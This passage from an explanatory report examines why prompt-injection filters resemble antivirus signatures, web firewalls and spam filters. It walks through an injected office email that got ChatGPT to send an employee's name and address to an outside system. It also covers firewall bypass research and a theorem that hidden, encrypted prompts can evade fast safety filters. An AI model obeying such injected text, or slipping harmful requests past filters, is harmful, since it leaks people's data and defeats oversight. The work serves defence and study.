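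Signatures remain useful for malware that recurs. They take little computing power, and they can identify a specific threat, which helps people clean up an infected computer. Heuristics often produce only a generic label. Botacin, Domingues and colleagues (2022), in *AntiViruses under the Microscope*, examined the inner workings of popular products and concluded that most of their detection ability still comes from static checks, which inspect a file without running it. Signatures are only one kind of static check, so this does not show that signatures alone account for most detection.

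Reputation systems can give extra scrutiny to a file that no other computer has seen, because harmless programs are mostly copies of one another. In the campus computer labs where Oberheide and colleagues tested their system, people ran programs about 20,500 times a day, but only 217 of those programs were distinct. A prompt filter can't treat unfamiliar wording as suspicious in the same way, because nearly all harmless emails are new.

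### 7,680 ways to ask for the minutes

Consider a harmless request: "Please send me the minutes of Tuesday's meeting before lunch." Each part has substitutes that leave the meaning nearly unchanged.

| Part | Choices | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | please, could you, can you, would you | 4 |
| Verb | send me, email me, forward me, get me | 4 |
| Object | the minutes, the notes, the write-up | 3 |
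| Meeting | of Tuesday's meeting, from Tuesday's meeting, of the Tuesday meeting, from the Tuesday meeting, from the meeting on Tuesday | 5 |
| Deadline | before lunch, by noon, by midday, by twelve | 4 |
| Closing | nothing, thanks, thank you, many thanks | 4 |

This gives 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 3,840 wordings. The deadline can also come first, which doubles the total to 7,680. A filter that stored whole sentences would need an entry for each.

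A regular expression works much better, since it can list the 24 choices and match every combination in either order. Each new choice adds only one entry to the pattern, even though the choices multiply into thousands of wordings. But if whoever writes the pattern overlooks a fifth verb, 1,920 more wordings get through. A colleague could also write, "I missed Tuesday and I have to brief the director at noon. Is there anything I can read?" A person would send the minutes, and a capable assistant probably would too, but the message contains almost nothing that the pattern lists.

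Rewriting is also easier in language than in code. A metamorphic virus has to preserve the exact effect of its instructions, because a small mistake can stop it from working. A language model can follow a request that is vague, misspelled or only implied, so an attacker needs no special tool to produce variants. A meaning-based filter, such as the embedding matchers in the previous section, catches more of these variants, but it still has to separate a malicious request from a legitimate one with the same meaning.

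### An attack that read like office email

In March 2026, OpenAI published a real example, an email that outside researchers had used against ChatGPT the year before. It read like a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring and listed several routine tasks. Among them were instructions for the assistant to find an employee's name and address and submit them to an outside system, supposedly as a compliance check. The email also included a claim that the assistant had permission.

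The attack succeeded in 50 percent of tests. In those tests, the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about a new employee process. That broad request suited the attacker, so the rate might not hold for other requests, and OpenAI does not give the number of trials. Still, a 50 percent success rate is far too high for an assistant with access to personnel records.

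OpenAI uses the case to criticize "AI firewalling", its term for putting an input filter in front of an agent. It says these filters usually miss fully developed attacks like this one. It gives no detection rates, and its reasoning is stronger than its evidence. As with the stranger's message about sales figures, the same words could appear in a legitimate message. This attack depends on a false claim about who authorized the transfer, and no list of suspicious phrases can show that the claim is false.

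### What can be watched in an agent

Malware has to run to do harm, and antivirus companies used this to detect it through generic decryption and behavior monitoring. The nearest equivalent for an agent is to watch its tool calls. However an attacker words the request for personnel data, the agent has to retrieve the data and send it somewhere, and the software around the model can record the tool, the content and the destination before anything leaves. OpenAI distinguishes a source, through which an attacker can influence the system, from a sink, an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. There are usually only a few sinks, however many ways an attack can be worded, and OpenAI has built some of its own protections around them.

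Cohen's objection applies here too, because sending email is a normal use of an email assistant, just as writing to a file is a normal use of a computer. A monitor therefore has to determine whether the owner wanted this particular message sent. It can at least compare the destination with the owner's request, which a simple input filter doesn't have access to. Cohen also suggested raising an alarm at events that are rare in normal use, but warned that an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it.

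Some attacks also leave no tool call to inspect. If a candidate hides instructions in a CV and the hiring tool writes an undeservedly flattering summary, the summary is the harm. A monitor watching the agent's actions would flag nothing, because the employer asked for a summary. The comparison with malware therefore holds best for agents that take actions, and it favors monitoring those actions over collecting more attack phrases.

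Prompt filters that only read the input could be tested the way antivirus scanners are. In a retrospective test, the tester runs an old version of a scanner against malware that appeared after that version's release. A tester could likewise freeze a prompt filter's signatures and run it on later attacks. Even this test may overestimate how well the filter works, since an attacker can try new versions of an attack against the filter before using them, as malware authors do with scanning services. If prompt filters behave like antivirus signatures, high recall on known attacks will be weak evidence of high recall on new ones.

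## Web application firewalls and inputs that are read in two ways

A web application firewall resembles a prompt filter more closely than an antivirus scanner does, because it checks text before another program acts on it. The firewall inspects each HTTP request, the message a browser sends to load a page or submit a form, before the website receives it. A request contains an address, headers that describe the message, often cookies that identify the visitor, and sometimes a body with whatever the visitor typed or uploaded.

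### Rules for requests

A typical rule specifies a part of the request, a test and an action. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that blocks any request in which a certain form field contains "DROP TABLE", the command that deletes a table from a database. On a furniture shop's website, the same rule might block a customer searching for a drop table. Instead of blocking a request, a rule can log it or make the visitor solve a puzzle to show they are human.

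Few website owners write all their own rules. Vendors supply rule sets and update them as new attacks appear. Many vendors start from OWASP's Core Rule Set, a collection of generic rules, and operators can choose how strictly to apply it. Rules often use regular expressions, as prompt filters do, and some products add a learned detector.

Ivan Ristic built ModSecurity, a widely used open-source firewall, between 2002 and 2009. In *Protocol-Level Evasion of Web Application Firewalls*, Ristic (2012) recalled that web application firewalls became accepted practice only after a long struggle, and that the decisive push came when the payment card industry's security council added them to its compliance rules. A company could therefore have good reason to install one regardless of how many attacks it stopped.

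Firewalls are also useful for virtual patching. When researchers find a flaw in a website's software, the owner may need days or months to install the corrected version. A virtual patch is a firewall rule that blocks requests exploiting that flaw in the meantime.

### One message, two readings

Every rule depends on the firewall interpreting a request the same way the website will. If their interpretations differ, the firewall may find only a harmless message in the request and let through an attack that the website will process.

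*Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) described this problem in network intrusion detection systems, which inspect copies of network traffic and raise an alarm when a known pattern appears. Data crosses a network in small packets, which the receiving computer reassembles, and the detection system has to reassemble its own copies in the same way.

Suppose the monitor looks for the word ATTACK, and a sender transmits it one letter per packet with an extra X in the middle. If the monitor accepts the packet containing the X and the receiving computer discards it, the monitor reads ATXTACK and finds no match, while the computer reads ATTACK. Ptacek and Newsham called this insertion. In the reverse case, evasion, the monitor discards a packet that the computer accepts, and might read ATTCK instead of ATTACK.

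Making the monitor stricter reduces insertion but makes evasion easier, and making it more lenient does the opposite. The monitor has to interpret packets exactly as the receiving computer does. When two packets contained conflicting data for the same position, Windows NT always kept the older data, while several versions of Unix sometimes kept the newer. The packets don't indicate which system will receive them. Ptacek and Newsham called such cases ambiguous, meaning that the monitor needs a second source of information to resolve them.

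Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular products with a known attack on web servers. All four raised an alarm when the request arrived in the ordinary way. They then sent the same request in unusual packet sequences that the target computer still reassembled correctly, and every product missed several. They concluded that a skilled attacker could completely elude each product. They also warned against ranking the products by the number of failed tests, since a single bug could cause a group of failures.

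Unlike these monitors, a web application firewall handles the request itself rather than a copy, so it can refuse anything ambiguous. But it still has to interpret the request, and Ristic (2012), in *ModSecurity and ModSecurity Core Rule Set Multipart Bypasses*, called differences of interpretation "possibly the most difficult aspect" of building such a firewall. According to the abstract of his Black Hat talk, *Confessions of a WAF Developer* (2012), these differences can hide any class of attack, and virtual patches are especially vulnerable.

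### Searching for differences automatically

Researchers used to look for these differences by hand. Black Hat's *Break the Wall from Bottom* (2024) describes a tool that automates the search. Its makers ran it against 14 firewalls and 20 web frameworks. A web framework is a set of ready-made components for building websites, including the code that interprets requests.

Akhavani and colleagues did a similar search on five firewalls and seven frameworks. They chose simple attacks that every firewall blocked in its default configuration. A program then generated 373,670 requests by changing only the parts around the attack. The researchers counted a bypass only if the firewall passed the request and the framework behind it extracted the attack. They required extraction because most firewalls let through malformed requests that they cannot interpret. Without this requirement, more than half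 of the altered requests might have counted as bypasses, although no website could have processed them.

After removing redundant alterations, the researchers had 1,207 distinct bypasses, which they sorted into 24 classes. Dividing 1,207 by the 373,670 attempts would not give the success rate, because they removed duplicates only from the first number. All seven frameworks accepted at least one of the disguised requests. The researchers bypassed ModSecurity and the firewalls from Cloudflare, Microsoft and Google, but not Amazon's, although the paper's abstract lists it among those bypassed.

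The Amazon result suggests that careful interpretation can close many of these gaps. Akhavani and colleagues built a tool that interprets each request strictly by the published standard, discards optional parts and writes out a clean version, so the firewall and the website receive the same unambiguous text. They tested it on 63 of their bypasses. The tool rejected 55 and rewrote the other 8, which Cloudflare's firewall then blocked.

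The tool's perfect score comes from a static test. The researchers did not run their search program against the new tool because they considered it unnecessary, so the score is little evidence of how the tool would perform against an attacker who adapts to it. The tool also handles only one of the three data formats in the study. Strictness has drawbacks too, because some legitimate software sends requests that break the standard, and the researchers do not blame vendors for accommodating it.

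### React2Shell

In late 2025 Lachlan Davidson found a flaw, known as React2Shell, in React, a popular open-source toolkit for building websites. It let anyone on the internet, without an account, run their own code on a server that used certain React components, even in the default configuration. It also affected Next.js, a framework built on React and maintained by the hosting company Vercel.

Davidson reported the flaw privately to Meta, React's original maker, and the React team announced it and released a corrected version four days later, on December 3. According to CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel’s sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell*, Vercel used those four days to coordinate defenses with the major cloud companies. It had firewall rules in place before the announcement, but in its first public notice, *Summary of CVE-2025-55182*, it told customers "do not rely on the WAF [web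 application firewall] for full protection".

A working exploit became public about 30 hours after the announcement, according to *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025), the discoverer's website. Fastly (2025), another firewall provider, dates the exploit's release to about 9 p.m. GMT on December 4. Earlier that evening, requests matching Fastly's rules for the flaw had peaked at 2,112 an hour. By 11 p.m. they had reached 36,792 an hour.

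Attackers and researchers also began looking for ways around the rules. Vercel's *React2Shell Security Bulletin* (2025) says that on December 5 the company offered $25,000 or $50,000, depending on severity, to anyone who could show a way past its protections. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025) reports that 116 researchers took part, and that Vercel paid out more than $1 million and shipped 20 firewall updates in 48 hours as reports came in. CyberScoop reports that 20 distinct bypass techniques earned $50,000 each. One of the researchers later put the number at 23, in an account quoted by mtlynch, in *The React2Shell Story and What Happened Next.js*, which would also fit a total of "over $1 million".

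Hacktron's *$170k in Bypasses* reports that at least some of the bypasses used differences in how the firewall and the application interpreted a request. Vercel's chief executive, posting on X as rauchg, said the company had updated its firewall to interpret Flight, the format in which these React components exchange data. This addresses the problem that Ptacek and Newsham described, because the firewall can then match the application's interpretation of a request more closely.

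Other companies also had to revise their rules. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* lists one rule for the original exploit and another for bypasses. Cloudflare improved the second rule in an emergency update on December 10, described in its *WAF Release* (2025).

### Six million blocked attempts and 20 ways through

Vercel says its firewall blocked more than 6 million attempts to exploit the flaw in the weeks after the announcement, including 2.3 million in one 24-hour period. These counts, like any filter's log, don't include the attacks that got through.

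Vercel had also changed the environment in which its customers' programs run, so that a malicious request could not use the flaw to run code even if it passed the firewall. Vercel's Malte Ubl, posting on X as cramforce, explained that this second layer made it possible to measure how well the firewall worked. From that data Vercel concluded "with high confidence" that the firewall had been "extraordinarily effective". Vercel was assessing its own product, so the claim calls for some caution, but the data is much better evidence than a firewall's own log.

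A firewall with 20 known holes can still stop nearly all attacks, because the 6 million are attempts and the 20 are techniques. If, for illustration, attackers had used each technique 100 times before Vercel blocked it, 2,000 attempts would have got through against 6 million blocked, and the firewall's recall would be 99.97 percent. On a test set of only those 20 techniques, recall would have been zero before the updates and, if they worked, 100 percent afterward.

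Most attempts were probably close copies of public exploits, since Fastly recorded a surge in attacks within two hours of the exploit's release. An attacker who will accept any vulnerable website can send the same request to thousands of them and ignore the ones that block it. A single rule stops every copy of that request, and a hosting company can install the rule for all its customers at once.

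A specialist needs only one technique that works on the chosen target. The reward program attracted specialists, who found 20 techniques that got past rules experts had designed with the React team's help. Finding them wasn't easy, since 20 techniques among 116 researchers suggests that most found nothing new. But $50,000 is not much to a criminal group that expects to steal more, and such a group wouldn't have reported its technique to Vercel.

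Early warning also helped, because Davidson's private report gave the defenders four days to write rules. Defenders get no such warning when an attacker finds a flaw first. Cloudflare has traditionally promised to turn a newly published exploit into a working rule within 12 hours, but now says this is too slow because of the most advanced AI models. It runs a learned detector in front of its signatures to catch variants that nobody has yet described.

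Vercel told customers throughout that installing the corrected software was the only complete fix, and that firewall rules "can never guarantee 100% coverage". By mid-December 2025, Palo Alto Networks had confirmed that attacks using the flaw had hit more than 60 organizations. A year later, Arghire (2026), in *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation*, reported that one campaign had hit more than 400. Bulk attacks evidently still work against systems that have neither the corrected software nor an effective firewall rule.

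Even a good filtering rule works only on the data it checks. In October 2026, Vercel's firewall blocked incoming requests that exploited a flaw in Node.js, software that runs many web applications. It did not cover data that an application fetched from other servers, according to Firerun's *Node.js Brotli Bug Allows RCE, and Vercel's WAF Only Covers Inbound* (2026). Greshake and colleagues found the same gap in the input filters of some early chatbots.

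### How parameterized queries stopped SQL injection

SQL injection was for years one of the main attacks that web application firewalls tried to stop, and programmers eventually found a way to prevent it without recognizing attacks at all. SQL is a language for querying databases. A shop's website might look up a customer by inserting whatever the visitor typed into a prepared piece of SQL:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

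The quotation marks around a visitor's name in an SQL query show where the name starts and ends. The name O'Brien breaks the query because the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and parses the rest of the name as SQL. O'Brien gets an error message, but an attacker can write valid SQL after the apostrophe, which the database then runs.

A firewall can search the form field for SQL commands, but it has to predict what the database will make of the text. It may also block an innocent O'Brien. A parameterized query avoids the prediction. The program first sends the database a query with a placeholder:

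`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = ?`

The database works out the structure of this query before it handles the name, which the program supplies separately. Because the structure is already fixed, nothing in the name can add a command. The database only compares the name with the surnames in the table, so O'Brien finds his account and an attacker who enters a line of SQL finds no match.

This defense doesn't sort inputs into good and bad, so it has no recall or false positive rate. It also doesn't need an update when somebody invents a new attack. But developers have to build it into the program, which is why SQL injection took so long to decline. David C writes that researchers first described the attack in the 1990s and that it peaked around 2010, when SQL was a core part of many websites but few of them had dealt with the risk. A decade of breaches led to safer default settings,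 and he says the attack is now rare on websites.

### Prompts have no placeholder

David C's post for the National Cyber Security Centre argues that this success makes it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection. Security staff who know SQL injection may expect prompt injection to have a similar cure. But a model processes instructions and data together. No earlier step fixes the structure of the task, so text in a candidate's CV can change the task as well as supply data for it.

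Developers can mark data more clearly, try to detect attacks, or train models to give instructions priority over data. David C regards all three as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He concludes that prompt injection in current models may never be completely fixable in the way SQL injection is.

David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them, such as an email assistant that forwards sales figures to a stranger. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in conventional software. If they cannot fix it in a language model, they have to limit the damage the model can do, mainly with fixed rules outside the model that restrict its actions. He adds that a language model may be the wrong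 tool for a job that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

His warning about deny-listing, or blocking known bad phrases, follows from the same view, since an attacker can always find another wording. He also tells buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who can explain how their product reduces it.

No list of signatures can be complete, because attackers can always find new wordings, but an incomplete list can still be useful. Attackers also had many ways to write a React2Shell request, and Vercel's incomplete rules still blocked millions of attempts. The more serious problem is that prompt injection has no complete fix. A firewall rule for React2Shell had to work only until the website's owner installed the corrected version, after which a bypass was useless. A bypass of a prompt filter stays useful until the defender discovers it.

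Vercel also had an easier task than the maker of a prompt filter. It was guarding against attacks on one flaw, and those attacks came through a data format with definite rules that its engineers could build into the firewall. English has no such rules, and a filter simpler than the model it protects will interpret some messages differently from the model.

React2Shell therefore suggests that prompt filters will stop most bulk attacks in which someone sends a published injection to thousands of mailboxes, because one signature can match every copy. They will probably fail against a specialist who targets one particular assistant and can keep trying. The prediction about bulk attacks is less certain because a React2Shell request has to trigger a specific fault in a specific program, which limits how much an attacker can change it, whereas an attacker can use a language model to reword an injection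 for each mailbox with almost no effort.

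## Filters that are weaker than the model they protect

A filter that interpreted every message the way a language model does would have to be about as capable as the model, and few companies run a filter that large.

### Why filters are small

A filter has to check every email, web page and search result before the agent can use it, which adds to the owner's wait. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes a detector with versions of 86 million and 22 million parameters. It labels text benign or malicious and examines at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta advises developers to split longer texts and scan the pieces in parallel. The smaller version stops slightly fewer attacks but cuts delay and computation by 75 percent, according to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*. Some filters are much larger, but *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports that methods with strong detection can be too slow for live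 chat.

A separate filter is also easier to change than a model. When someone finds a new jailbreak, a company can block it at the filter without retraining anything, as Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains.

A keyword list is the extreme case, because checking one word against a hundred patterns takes perhaps a few thousand simple steps. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) reports that a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters performs about 3.6 billion multiplications for each token it writes when working with a long text. The leading models are far larger.

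The model uses its computation to work out what a text means, so it can understand messages that a weaker filter misses. A filter that withholds every message containing the word "Monday" still passes "the day after Sunday", which any language model can interpret. A learned detector recognizes more of these rephrasings than a word filter does, but it still misses some that the model understands. *DecipherGuard* (2025) found that Llama Guard, a Meta filter built from a language model, missed harmful requests in less common languages and in formats unlike its training data.

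### Puzzles that take time to solve

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) formalized this gap as a theorem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They published a revised version at ICLR, a machine learning conference, as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to send messages "to the future". Anyone can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of time, even with many computers.

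In the 1996 version of the time-lock puzzle, the maker multiplies two secret primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and publishes *n* with another number, *r*. The solver squares *r*, keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*, squares that remainder, and continues for *t* rounds. Each round needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. The maker can reach the answer faster because squaring *t* times raises *r* to the power 2<sup>*t*</sup>, and anyone who knows *p* and *q* can replace that enormous exponent with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

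If *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, then *n* is 77, and the solver's ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker divides 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, by 60, takes the remainder, 4, and computes 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 directly. With numbers this small the results soon repeat, so the solver could skip ahead too. With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows how to skip ahead without *p* and *q*. If *t* were a billion, the solver would need a billion squarings and the maker only a few thousand multiplications.

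### The theorem

The theorem also assumes a harmless-prompt generator, a program that writes prompts like those of honest users. Ball and colleagues model it as a language model that computes a probability for each possible next token and uses random digits to pick one. Its prompts must vary widely, which is a reasonable assumption for a chatbot with millions of users.

Two sources of text are computationally indistinguishable if no program within a given limit on running time can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing. Cryptographers measure this by how much more often a program flags text from one source than from the other. For a filter, this difference is its recall on the attacker's prompts minus its false positive rate on harmless ones. If the attacker's prompts are indistinguishable from harmless ones, a filter that flags 1 percent of harmless prompts will catch only about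 1 percent of the attacks.

The theorem can now be stated. For any sufficiently varied harmless-prompt generator, there exist an attacker's prompt generator and a language model such that:

1. The attacker's prompts make the model produce harmful output.
2. On harmless prompts, the model almost always behaves like an ordinary model.
3. No input filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish the attacker's prompts from harmless ones.

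In the theorem, a filter is "much faster" than the model if it takes far fewer than *t*<sup>*ε*</sup> steps, where *t* is the number of steps the model takes per token and *ε* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The filter's makers may test the model on any prompts they like, but the filter has no access to the model's internal workings. It also has to let harmless prompts through, since a filter that blocked everything would stop every attack. Harmful requests have to be rare among all possible requests, so that honest users don't trigger the harmful behavior by chance.

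The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which nobody has proved. Decades of experience support the 1996 version, although a large quantum computer would break it. Researchers have since built puzzles that they expect to withstand such a computer.

### How the proof works

A generated prompt contains information about the random digits used to produce it. If two coin tosses decide whether a request opens with "please", "could you", "can you" or "would you", anyone who knows the generator can infer both tosses from the opening. Usually the choices aren't equally likely, though, and if three of the four possible results lead to the same word, that word doesn't reveal which of the three came up. Ball and colleagues designed a sampling method that carries the leftover randomness into later choices, so the finished prompt determines all the digits used.

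The attack then replaces the random digits with a time-lock puzzle and a harmful request encrypted with the puzzle's solution. The puzzle includes a product of two primes, which is not a random number, so the attack disguises the puzzle to look random to any program without time to solve it. The generator turns these digits into a prompt as it would any others, so the prompt reads like an ordinary request.

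The model in the proof recovers the digits from every prompt and spends the time needed to solve a puzzle. If the result is a harmful request, the model carries it out. Otherwise it answers the visible prompt.

If the assumption about puzzles holds, a fast filter cannot pick out the attacker's prompts. Otherwise, somebody could use the filter to tell a disguised puzzle from random digits in less time than the assumption allows. Running a thousand such filters at once would not help, because the squarings needed to solve the puzzle have to happen one after another.

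### Versions with keys, and output filters

Ball and colleagues also prove versions of the result against stronger filters, but these assume more cooperation from the model. In one version, the attacker and the model share a secret key, which lets the model recognize and decrypt hidden requests. In another, the model has a public key that anyone can use to hide a request that only the model can recover. The filter fails even if it has the public key.

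| Version | Filters that fail | Unproven assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Time-lock puzzle | Input filters much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Secret key | All efficient input filters | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| Public key | All efficient input filters | Public-key encryption is secure |
| Output filter | All efficient output filters | Time-lock puzzles exist |

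"Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, so an efficient filter can still be slower than the model. The key versions rest on weaker assumptions than the main theorem does, but these are also unproven. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* notes that the fundamental security of public-key encryption remains an open question, at a time when AI is solving famous mathematical problems.

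An output filter checks the model's answer together with the prompt. The theorem about output filters applies when the harm in an answer is hard to recognize. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They construct a model and a measure of harm for which no efficient filter can separate harmful answers from safe ones, because the measure can use more computing time than the filter has. They concede that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. An email assistant that sends sales figures to an unknown address is much closer to the easy case, if the filter knows which addresses the owner trusts.

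Some filters, such as the one Ahmed and colleagues describe, can rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of blocking it. Ball and colleagues show that these filters also fail if there are watermarks (hidden statistical marks in text) that survive the edits.

### What the theorem does not prove

The proof uses a specially constructed model whose behavior its makers call contrived. No known chatbot searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain the theorem's scope in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Greg Gluch, who helped prove the theorem. It shows that an attacker who can replace the model with a malicious version can defeat the filter, but not that anyone can jailbreak a given, honestly trained model. Quanta Magazine goes further than the theorem when it concludes that there will always be a way past a filter, whatever future technology brings.

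Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body may have to impose a filter on a model it cannot inspect. Such a filter has to work for every possible model, so one counterexample is enough to show that it fails. They conclude that government auditors should have access to models' internals. This is a good argument about auditors, but it has much less force for a company that trained its own model and only wants to stop strangers from misusing it.

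They also point out that weaknesses which first looked artificial have led to real attacks. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. But people remember such cases because someone exploited the flaw, and nobody keeps count of the theoretical flaws that never led to an attack.

Deployed systems provide better evidence. In October 2025, researchers reported exploiting the difference in ability between safeguards and models in several widely used chatbots. In August 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*, another team reported a related gap in two of them. No company had built these models to cooperate with attackers. The attacks seem to need only a general-purpose model that follows instructions and can do many kinds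 of work on a text.

The theorem also applies only to filters that are much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues don't give a value for *ε*, but if it were one half and the model took a trillion steps per token, the theorem would cover filters that take far fewer than a million steps. It would not cover a filter that used one hundredth of the model's computation, which would be 10 billion steps. A keyword list is easily fast enough for the theorem to apply. Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters, may not be, even though the models it protects can be much larger. The 2026 paper's conclusion that "resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability" therefore goes further than the theorem, which does not rule out an effective filter with half the model's computing power.

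Like Cohen's proof about viruses, the theorem shows that undetectable attacks exist, but not how common they are. Most attackers don't need cryptography, since the filters in earlier sections missed many attacks written in plain English. To estimate next month's losses, an operator would learn more from a log of successful attacks than from the theorem.

### A filter as strong as the model

Replacing a weak filter with one as large as the model would roughly double the computation needed for reading, because the filter would have to process everything the model reads. The model would also have to wait for it. Marinov and Fitzgerald argue that if the filter were as capable as the model and more trustworthy, the company could use it in place of the model, and that if it were no more trustworthy, somebody would have to check the filter, which is as hard as checking the model. They add that an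 equally strong filter might still be vulnerable to attacks designed for it.

These objections are strongest when the owner distrusts the model itself. In a prompt injection, the owner usually trusts the model and distrusts the email. A second copy of the model can then be a useful filter because it can only pass or block a message. An attacker who takes control of it can get past the filter but can't use it to send anyone's documents. The attacker still needs one text that works on both copies, although a text that works on one may well work on the other.

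Checking in stages can save companies a great deal of computation on ordinary traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes systems in which a lightweight classifier handles the clear cases and passes only doubtful ones to a larger model. But this doesn't solve the problem in the theorem. If the first stage cannot distinguish hidden attacks from harmless text, and it refers 5 percent of harmless texts to the second, it will refer only about 5 percent of the hidden attacks, and the larger model will never receive the rest. Dorzhiev's robot had this weakness, since its keyword stage cleared every attack that succeeded.

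A more promising option is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it processes a text. A probe needs little extra computation because it can use work the model has already done. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compared probes with separate filters placed in front of a model with 3 billion parameters. The smallest separate filter had 780 million parameters. One of the more elaborate probes was over twice as fast as that filter and used 1 gigabyte less memory.

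The theorem assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals, so it does not cover probes, which read the model's internal activity. If the model has to decode a hidden request before following it, the decoded meaning may show up in that activity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites a 2025 study by Youstra and colleagues which found that probes defend better than separate language models against requests written in cipher. But a customer who rents a model over the internet usually cannot add a probe, because they cannot access the model's internal activity.

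More computing power alone would not stop the email about sales figures, because a filter of any size would still need information about what the owner wants.

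## Spam filtering and why it held up better

People with a mailbox at a large provider now see little spam, even though spam filters have the same two problems that let attackers past the filters in earlier sections. A spam filter is far less capable than the person whose mail it sorts, and spammers can reword a message as often as they like. The filters improved, but spammers also work under limits that an attacker writing to an agent may not face.

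### From keyword rules to word probabilities

Early spam filters looked for telltale phrases, as signature filters for prompt injection do. The programmer Paul Graham spent six months writing such rules, as he describes in *A Plan for Spam* (2002). Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7 percent of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of his other mail. The last few percent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate messages.

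Graham then had a program choose the words. It counted every word in about 4,000 spams and 4,000 legitimate messages and gave each word a spam probability. Some of the best indicators had never occurred to him, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red text. Words such as "though" and "tonight" lowered the estimated probability that a message was spam.

A small example shows how the probabilities combine. Suppose a filter has learned from 1,000 spams and 1,000 legitimate messages. The counts are invented.

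| Word | Spams with the word | Legitimate messages with the word | Spam probability | Odds of spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refinance | 90 | 10 | 0.9 | 9 to 1 |
| offer | 80 | 20 | 0.8 | 4 to 1 |
| agenda | 10 | 90 | 0.1 | 1 to 9 |

If spam and legitimate mail are equally common and words occur independently, the odds for each word multiply. A message with "refinance" and "offer" has odds of 9 × 4 = 36 to 1 of being spam, a probability of 36/37, or 97 percent. Graham's filter blocked anything above 90 percent, so it would block this message. Adding "agenda" divides the odds by 9, which leaves 4 to 1, or 80 percent, and the message gets through. A second word with the same effect would lower the probability to 31 percent.

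Graham's program used the fifteen words in each message whose spam probabilities were farthest from 0.5. It missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate mail. Those results are for a filter trained and used on his own mail, but Graham wanted every user to have a personal filter. He received a lot of mail about the programming language Lisp and no spam that mentioned it, so the word worked almost like a password. A spammer writing to a million people could not know which words would work that way for each of them.

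Graham also asked how well spammers would do if they knew exactly how the filter worked, which is the test Kerckhoffs set for ciphers. They would have to make their spam indistinguishable from the recipient's ordinary mail, and he thought this would be very hard to do with a sales pitch. He expected the spam that got through to be a neutral sentence and a link, which would tempt few people.

### Disguised spelling and borrowed words

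Spammers responded by disguising words, for example as "vi@gra". This beats a keyword list until somebody adds the new spelling. It works less well against a statistical filter, which learns the spelling from the next batch of spam. Since honest senders don't write "vi@gra", the disguise soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the ordinary word. American Scientist's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* also points out that the intended recipients are people, which limits how far a spammer can garble a word.

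Adding innocent words was a more serious threat. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how well it worked. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages labeled by volunteer Hotmail users and tested them on 10,000 later messages. One was a naive Bayes filter, which combines word probabilities much as Graham's did. The other used maximum entropy, a method that adjusts the weights of all the words together. They then calculated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

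| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes: words (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Common in ordinary English, rare in spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First useful words found by testing the filter | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best words found by testing the filter | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already used them. Attackers who could send test messages and see which ones arrived needed far fewer words. When nobody was attacking it, the maximum entropy filter missed 31 percent fewer spams than the other filter, but attackers who could test it could fool it much more easily. A buyer who compared the two filters on old mail would therefore have chosen the one more vulnerable to these attackers.

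When Lowd and Meek added words from the tested lists to each spam message, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63 to 87 percent less spam than before, and the maximum entropy filter blocked almost none. They then retrained both filters on a batch that contained altered spam, and both again blocked about as much as they had originally. But the attacker in this test kept using the same list of 1,000 words, so the result shows that an overused trick soon stops working, not that a filter can keep up with an attacker who keeps finding new words. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" it can.

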